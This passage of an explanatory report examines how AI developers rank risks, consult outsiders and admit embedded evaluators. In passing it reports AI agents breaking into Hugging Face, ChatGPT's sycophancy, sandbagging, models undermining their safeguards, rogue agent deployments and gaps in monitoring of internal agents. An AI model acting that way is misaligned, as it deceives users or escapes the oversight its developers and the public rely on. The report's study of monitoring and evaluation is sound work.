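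Companies also tend to consult outsiders late. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which take place after the team has made the main design decisions. A person who tries a prototype can say that a button is confusing, but has little chance of persuading the company to build something else. None of the ten interviewees described setting a system's objectives with its users or other affected people. Nearly all said management, or a customer's management, had imposed the objectives.

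Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with managers' or colleagues' personal beliefs. One interviewee, who had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group, said managers were willing to "do a bit" only when bad press threatened the company's numbers. He also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want" from stakeholders.

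This evidence is about commercial AI in general, and frontier developers may behave differently. The researchers mentioned stakeholder involvement when recruiting participants, so the sample probably overrepresents people who are enthusiastic about it, which would make ordinary practice look better than it is. The guidance is also easier to follow for a system with one purpose. A company that makes software for sorting job applications can consult some applicants, but a general-purpose model could affect almost anyone.

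### Why outside insights fail to reach decisions

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products and found that companies have become more willing to involve outsiders since 2023. Some companies now ask users to test and attack their systems, and some pass customer service complaints to the staff who audit products. Most of this work still happens late in development, and user researchers often stand between the public and decision-makers. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

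Money and time are the most common obstacles. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Outside specialists are expensive and have little free time, and some attempts to involve them failed because the budget was too small or their schedules did not fit the product's timeline. Start-ups have even less money and time to spare than large technology companies.

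Even a well-funded team may be unable to show outsiders the information they need. Privacy rules can stop a developer of medical AI from sharing internal data with the clinicians who could judge it. Limits on collecting demographic data make it hard to find users from marginalised groups, and managers are often reluctant to reveal unfinished features. The rules on privacy and demographic data usually protect someone, so removing them is not a simple remedy.

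Information can also arrive through a channel designed for another purpose. A support desk exists to solve customers' problems, and its staff may have no way to pass on a complaint that the product treats a group unfairly. Similarly, people who label training data may notice a bias in their instructions, but they often work to tight deadlines for an outside contractor and have few ways to tell the developer.

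When evidence is split between companies, as in the earlier dating-site example, the company that receives complaints may not know what to ask for. Deng and colleagues note that an application's developer may not know how the underlying model was designed. The dating site could collect hundreds of complaints about one swindler without knowing which safeguard had failed, or whether the model's developer could change it.

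Someone with authority must then decide to act. One proposal is to bring outsiders into high-stakes decisions through a review board modelled on the ethics boards that approve medical research. The studies suggest that such boards are rare, and that existing ones often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the main development process. A board that can only advise may have no effect on the product, even if it receives every warning.

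Practitioners report more success when they can connect a concern to customer demand or regulation, including rules that have not yet taken effect. An outside warning therefore probably has more effect if an employee can present it as a lost sale or a legal risk. Deng and colleagues see a danger in relying on this approach, because companies can set up committees and fill in documents without changing what they build. They suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they identified.

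About two-thirds of the studies in the review used interviews, so it shows what practitioners believe is blocking them but gives little evidence of how much each obstacle matters. Most of the studies also concern older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues say that frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic need much more research. The Belfer study covers frontier developers, but only from the outside. The obstacles in the review could explain many of the missing responses in the Belfer data, but nobody has yet checked this by tracking a large set of outside findings through a frontier developer.

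### When the public changed a developer's policy

Some frontier developers have asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on it. The consultation had a much smaller effect on the company's product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said the consultation had led it to add one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the model's constitution, a document of dozens of principles used in training.

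OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, when it surveyed about 1,000 people in different countries and compared their views with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It reported that people largely agreed with the rules, and it made some changes where they did not. In both cases the public could influence the policy, but the company decided which suggestions to adopt.

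Uninvited complaints have sometimes achieved more. Complaints about ChatGPT's flattery led OpenAI to withdraw the update and change its rules for releasing models. The users who complained were customers and could stop using the product. The schoolgirls in Almendralejo had no such leverage over the maker of the app their classmates used, because they had never been its customers.

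## Do developers and outsiders put the same risks first?

Developers and outside experts both put weapons and cyberattacks near the top of their lists. Experts also rank highly some risks that no test of a single model can measure, such as a race between AI companies or the concentration of power. Developers' safety frameworks set no thresholds for these risks. The public worries more than experts do about losing jobs to AI. These disagreements are partly about which harms matter most and partly about facts, some of which a developer's records can settle.

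### How a risk gets onto a developer's list

A safety framework ranks risks crudely, by selecting a few for special treatment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) selects three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (models that speed up AI research). OpenAI tests major new models for these capabilities and promises not to release a model that reaches a threshold until its safeguards are strong enough.

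A risk must meet five criteria to become a tracked category. The table below applies them to the scam letters from the first section. The verdicts in the last column are illustrative and not OpenAI's.

| Criterion | What it requires | Scam letters |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from the capability to severe harm | Partly: the path is clear but leads to smaller losses |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Partly: tests can score the writing but not the losses |
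| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No: reported US losses to AI-related scams were $893 million in 2025 |
| Net new | Not achievable with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost, or by the same people | Partly: the fraud is old, but AI makes it cheaper |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Immediate harm, or harm that nobody can feasibly undo | Yes: the money is usually gone at once |

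Fraud falls short of the severity criterion by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI deliberately sets this threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it has other safeguards for lesser harms. The measurability criterion is harder to defend as a way of ranking risks, because a risk is no smaller when nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of "research categories", which could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. They include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards.

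OpenAI also puts nuclear weapons on the second list, because a builder would need fissile material and special equipment, and because nobody can fully study the risk without classified information. Since the second reason is about access to information rather than the size of the risk, a government laboratory with the right clearances could use the same five criteria and reach a different answer.

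OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risk categories in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks don't fit the criteria, and that it bans the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need societal solutions. A company could accept that argument and still consider the problems enormous, because the argument concerns only who can fix them. Fortune (2025) reported that some members of the European Parliament worried about a similar change in a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which changed disinformation tests from mandatory to a voluntary consideration. Fortune also noted that persuasive ability isn't always harmful, since researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

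OpenAI decides which risks to track based on its own research and, where appropriate, feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. It does not list users or affected people among these sources. An internal group of senior staff recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

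### What the largest developers track in 2026

Listing a risk can bring it a great deal of money and attention. OpenAI's thresholds have two levels. A "High" capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The company also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work covered. It took these steps because of both the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging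 Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so.

OpenAI plans to revise the Preparedness Framework, and it already has a second framework for legal purposes. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules. It covers cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU's code names manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, although persuasion did not meet OpenAI's own criteria. OpenAI acknowledges that the two frameworks can also define catastrophic risk differently. A risk can therefore be a priority in the legal framework without being a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework.

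Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a different list. The July version sets thresholds for four situations:

- AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.
- AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones.
- AI with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, for example by interfering with the training of its successors.
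- AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although they are one of OpenAI's three tracked categories. It also reserves the word "catastrophic" for the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. So even two companies that train similar models, and presumably see similar test results, choose different lists of risks.

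Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must include the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, so outsiders can dispute that choice. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic thinks that, in the long term, it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether the case is good enough.

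Google DeepMind's thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the approach as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. In April 2026 the company made the ranking less crude by adding a lower tier, the tracked capability level. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these levels trigger assessment and mitigation when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical.

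### What the frameworks leave out

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the risks each framework covers. The totals below are counted from that list and don't reflect changes made in 2026.

| Risk | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
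| AI that automates AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomous AI | 5 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 |

Only Cohere and NVIDIA list discrimination as a risk. They also pay more attention than the other companies to risks in particular fields of use. Cohere mostly sells to businesses, which may care more about unlawful hiring decisions than about pathogens.

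A company may work on a harm that its framework doesn't list. OpenAI promised to let sycophancy block a release and added emotional reliance to its standard tests, though neither is a tracked category. Developers don't publish a complete internal ranking, so their frameworks are the best public evidence of what they would stop a release for, but a poor guide to the full range of their staff's work.

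Companies explain little in their frameworks about how they chose these risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so companies could close much of the gap between typical and good practice without new science.

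The median score for risk identification was 16%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 32%. Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four areas of risk, and most didn't explain why they had left out others. Even OpenAI and Meta, which published their criteria for including a risk, didn't explain why the excluded risks failed to meet them. Cohere did explain that it left out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers research on them immature. OpenAI responded to similar uncertainty by putting both on its research list.

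None of the twelve companies committed to a process for finding entirely new areas of risk, and all scored 10% or less on that criterion. Meta and xAI scored highest on modelling how a risk might lead to harm, with 41% and 31%. Meta, for example, sets out scenarios in which attackers use AI to break into a well-protected corporate network. But none of the twelve published probability or severity scores for its risks, so if a developer leaves out manipulation, an outsider can't tell whether the company considers it unlikely, mild, or serious but someone else's responsibility.

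These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company that promised a great deal and did nothing would score better than one with careful internal practices and a short framework. The benchmark is also demanding, and it comes from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on this one. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that looks at more than frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the current one. Their finding about missing probabilities depends less on the scoring than the overall ranking does, since it only requires checking whether the frameworks include them.

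### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt outside the companies to rank AI risks. It is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Some worked in industry, so not all of them were outsiders.

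The 24 risks came from a database that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

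Experts rated the severity of the risks in two scenarios. In the first, companies and governments carried on as they were, and in the second, they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
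| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within the top five means little. Only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth, and the confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe all overlap. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under dangerous capabilities or under weapons.

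Precautions changed the order more. With them, the experts still gave five risks a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Competition fell to 7%. A government deciding where to spend money would want both a ranking of risks as they stand today and a ranking of what would remain after sensible precautions, because the two differ.

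The frameworks concentrate on two of the top five risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons. They have no threshold for concentration of power, although Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes close, because it is partly meant to address a sudden shift in the global balance of power. OpenAI's criteria would probably exclude concentration of power, because power tends to accumulate gradually and testing a model's abilities can't measure who owns it. One expert on the panel also pointed to a conflict of interest, since the companies developing AI are often the best placed to benefit from this concentration.

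Developers treat competition as a condition they work under, whereas the experts rated it as a danger in its own right. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must first judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic stopped promising to reach acceptable safety levels regardless of what others do, reasoning that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Both arguments are reasonable for a single company, but they also describe the race that worries the experts.

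Experts agreed much less about which risks worried them most. Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to choose three top concerns from the full list, which included risks outside their field.

- 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks.
- 23.5% chose concentration of power.
- 22.1% chose disinformation and influence, which means deliberate campaigns, unlike the accidental falsehoods in the table above.
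- 21.6% chose the loss of a shared sense of reality, and the same share chose dangerous capabilities.

If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, and the most popular choice got only about twice that. Relying too heavily on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth for severity. A developer that wanted to adopt the experts' priorities would have to choose between the two rankings.

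### How much weight the expert ranking can bear

The percentages are averages of people's beliefs, and they look high. Even with precautions, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years. People who study AI risks and volunteer for surveys about them may be more worried than other experts. Specialists also often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments have given estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for an event with 800 million deaths instead of one million. The method may also inflate small chances, since someone who spreads 100 points over five levels can't easily express a probability of one in 100,000.

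The panel was 68% male, and 79% of its members came from Europe or North America. They answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so some might now rate loss of control higher. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which precautions would work or what they would cost. The results are better evidence that experts take many risks seriously than that any one risk has a 12% or 21% chance of ending in catastrophe.

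### Whom the experts hold responsible

The experts also rated how responsible each party is for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The definition of responsibility covered whether the party should take the lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and whether it contributes to the harm.

Developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, while affected stakeholders received 2 to 3 for most of them. Vulnerability ratings were higher for users and affected stakeholders, at 4 to 5, than for developers, at 3 to 4. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same is true of flying, where passengers are exposed to the danger and engineers and regulators have to prevent it. But aviation has liability rules and enforced standards that make up for the difference, and AI has few of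 these so far.

The experts rated who should deal with a risk, not who should rank it, so their low rating for affected people doesn't mean they think those people's priorities are unimportant. The pensioner with the forged bank letter can't retrain a model, so she would score low on skills and resources however much her opinion of fraud ought to count. Because the survey used a single rating, its results can't distinguish a party that has no duty to act from one that has no means to act.

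### Where the public and experts differ

The Delphi panel didn't include ordinary members of the public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024. Pew found its experts among the authors and presenters at AI conferences, so most of them worked on AI, while the Delphi panelists studied its risks.

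The public and the experts were similarly concerned about some harms. About 66% of the public and 70% of the experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group had that level of concern about biased decisions. The public was much more concerned than the experts about jobs (56% compared with 25%), and also more concerned about AI weakening the connections between people (57% compared with 37%).

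Some of the disagreement over jobs is about what will happen. Pew found that 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. But two people with the same forecast can worry to different degrees if only one of them is likely to lose their job. Usage data would help with the forecast by showing which tasks people hand over to AI, but showing whether anyone lost a job as a result would require employers' payroll records.

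The Delphi panel was closer to the public on this subject than Pew's experts were, since it still ranked inequality and unemployment among the five most dangerous risks after precautions. Measured expert opinion therefore depends on which experts a survey recruits. Pew's survey is also more than two years old, and it measured how concerned people were about harms without having them rank those harms, so it can't show what the public would want a developer to work on first.

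### How a ranking can flip

Two invented risks show why people with the same evidence can rank risks differently. Risk A causes 10,000 units of harm every year, which the developer can measure well because its telemetry records each case. Risk B has never happened but would cause 100 million units of harm if it did. Estimates of its yearly chance run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, so its expected harm (the chance multiplied by the harm) is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 units per year.

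| Yearly chance of B | Expected harm from B | Expected harm from A | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | A |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | B |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | B |

Better data about A would hardly help the developer decide which risk to put first. If its count could be wrong by 20% in either direction, A would cause between 8,000 and 12,000 units a year. The two risks would then be equal at some point between 1 in 12,500 and about 1 in 8,300, which is a tiny part of the range for B.

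B can still come first even when an analyst is fairly sure it is unlikely. If the analyst is 99% confident in the lowest estimate and gives the remaining 1% to the highest, B's expected harm is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,990 units. This is a good argument for including rare catastrophes in safety frameworks, but it is also a reason for caution, because anyone who proposes a large enough disaster can push a well-documented harm down the list with very little evidence. OpenAI's requirement of a plausible path to harm gives some protection against this.

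The order can change again when risks are ranked by how much harm a given sum of money would prevent. Suppose $10 million could either halve A, preventing 5,000 units of harm a year, or reduce B's chance by one-hundredth of its current value. Spending it on B would prevent 10,000 units a year under the highest estimate and only 10 under the lowest. B is the larger risk if its yearly chance is above 1 in 10,000, but spending the money on B is the better choice only if that chance is above 1 in 200.

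Some internal information could narrow the range for B. The disaster happens only if the model provides real help, someone uses it, and nobody stops them in time. A developer can test the first condition. If a careful trial showed that the model gave beginners almost no useful help, the highest estimate might fall to 1 in 20,000. B's expected harm would then be at most 5,000 units, and A would come first under every estimate. The other two conditions depend on how many groups want to cause such a disaster and how quickly the authorities would notice. An intelligence agency probably knows more about both than the developer does.

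### Disagreements that data can't settle

Suppose everyone agreed B's chance was exactly 1 in 10,000, so that the two risks had equal expected harm. Some people would still put B first, because a society might never recover from it. Others would choose A, because its victims are certain to exist and B may never happen. Still others might object more strongly to harm that falls on people who get nothing from the model. More telemetry wouldn't change any of their minds, because they already agree on the facts.

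The scales for ranking risks contain similar judgments. OpenAI's definition of severe harm equates thousands of deaths with hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or roughly $100 million per death. The Delphi study's catastrophic level equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Neither scale was meant to put a dollar value on lives, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent. Still, the dollar amounts per death differ by a factor of about 1,000. An attack that killed 5,000 people and did little economic damage would meet OpenAI's severity criterion but fall far short of the Delphi study's catastrophic level.

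The Delphi panel disagreed about both facts and values. Saeri and colleagues describe the disputes about who is vulnerable as largely factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve them. They describe the disputes about responsibility as largely about values. For example, whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what AI agents do on its machines depends on how much blame a distant cause deserves. On severity, the panel disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, a factual question with little history to learn from.

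A developer's internal information is most useful for a limited set of factual questions, such as what a model can do, how often people use it in a certain way, and how often its safeguards fail. Outsiders who disagree with the developer on these questions should usually want to see its records before insisting on their own ranking. The developer's staff have no such advantage in deciding how many scam victims should count as much as one death, or whether a harm that existed in 2021 deserves less attention than a new one. OpenAI's five criteria still answer some of these questions on behalf of everyone the models might affect.

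## Can outside evaluators be given the developer's view?

Embedded evaluators have close to an employee's access and can look at the records behind a developer's claims, usually at its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, gives the fullest account of how to arrange this. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced such arrangements, on quite different terms.

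### What an embedded evaluator can see

Suppose a developer claims that an automated monitor watches every AI agent working inside the company. A tester who can only send requests to a model cannot check this. An embedded evaluator could get a list of the agents that ran last week, compare it with the monitor's records, and find that the monitor covered 940 of 1,000. The evaluator could then ask engineers about the other 60, test whether the monitor raises an alarm when an agent misbehaves, and look up how staff responded to earlier alarms.

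Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because many risks, including gaps in monitoring, depend as much on the company's procedures and controls as on the model. Inspectors already work on site in other industries, including nuclear power, banking and meat production.

### Seven questions to settle in advance

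*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they start an assessment. The paper focuses on risks from a developer's internal use of AI.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents; agents' permissions and security controls; whether models behave as intended | All three, at a minimum |
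| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long does it last? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of them beforehand |
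| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about a serious finding? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board; in time, also a government body if the others fail to act |

These terms determine whether anyone outside the developer learns about the 60 unmonitored agents in the example. If the developer limits the assessment to how well the monitor reads the logs it receives, agents that send no logs are out of scope. GovAI's researchers therefore want evaluators to get any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluators. Continuous access also lets evaluators check that a fix still works after the developer's next software change.

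The developer would see the report before publication and could remove sensitive details, such as how to identify the agents that the monitor misses. It could not remove the finding just because it was embarrassing. The evaluator would control the text and tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. Unless a government body became involved, though, everyone deciding what to do about the 60 agents would work for the company or oversee it.

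### What the companies promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the approach.

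Within a week, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The open letter has five conditions:

- Evaluators control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no other significant business with the developer.
- Developers embed several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where their conclusions differ.
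- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. Developers can redact only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
- Evaluators have protection against retaliation for unflattering findings, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

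### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work at Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, but it gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

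OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Scope | METR's assessments of risk across the company | Specific questions agreed with each organisation |
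| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information but can't veto a report | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Delay | METR published its assessment of October 2026 on 5 November | OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication |
| Independence | Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends |

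OpenAI's agreements show how much the scope can matter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce will get access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff can use, and will see their full written reasoning. If Transluce requests more access, OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, even though their use inside OpenAI is a main reason for embedding evaluators. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will get the complete findings.

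Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation of a rule about conversations with OpenAI employees. If an engineer mentions at lunch that the 60 unmonitored agents run on an old server, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

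METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies models' internal calculations, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve safety, and will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

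Critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow, only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

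OpenAI's terms don't provide employee-like access, and Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to it. OpenAI's programme does better on two of the forum's other conditions, because it involves several organisations and lets Transluce take a dispute directly to the board-level committee. Anthropic comes much closer to meeting the condition on access. Both companies reserve a broader right to redact than the forum would allow, since much non-public information has little to do with security, privacy or any other critical interest.

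### What inside access has found

METR ran the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the company's system for monitoring its agents, and found several that nobody had known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks, and METR reported in October that the company had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since begun monitoring them.

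For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal model and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. The incidents that summer did not directly test this prediction, but they gave more reason for concern about internal agents.

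Until it approved the use of its private information, any company could have left the project without the public knowing, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also admitted that its need for good relationships affected its judgment. It objected to relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

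METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an outsider can find weaknesses in a developer's argument by reading it closely. For a review in March, METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

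In October, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" to low in August. The reviewers' best guess was that the new estimate was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

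The public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that the reviewers could read. These examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers still agreed the risk was low, but they had less reason to credit the monitoring for it. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it may not stay low as they improve.

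Public and private evidence also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August report. The public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but made it sound lower and more certain than it was.

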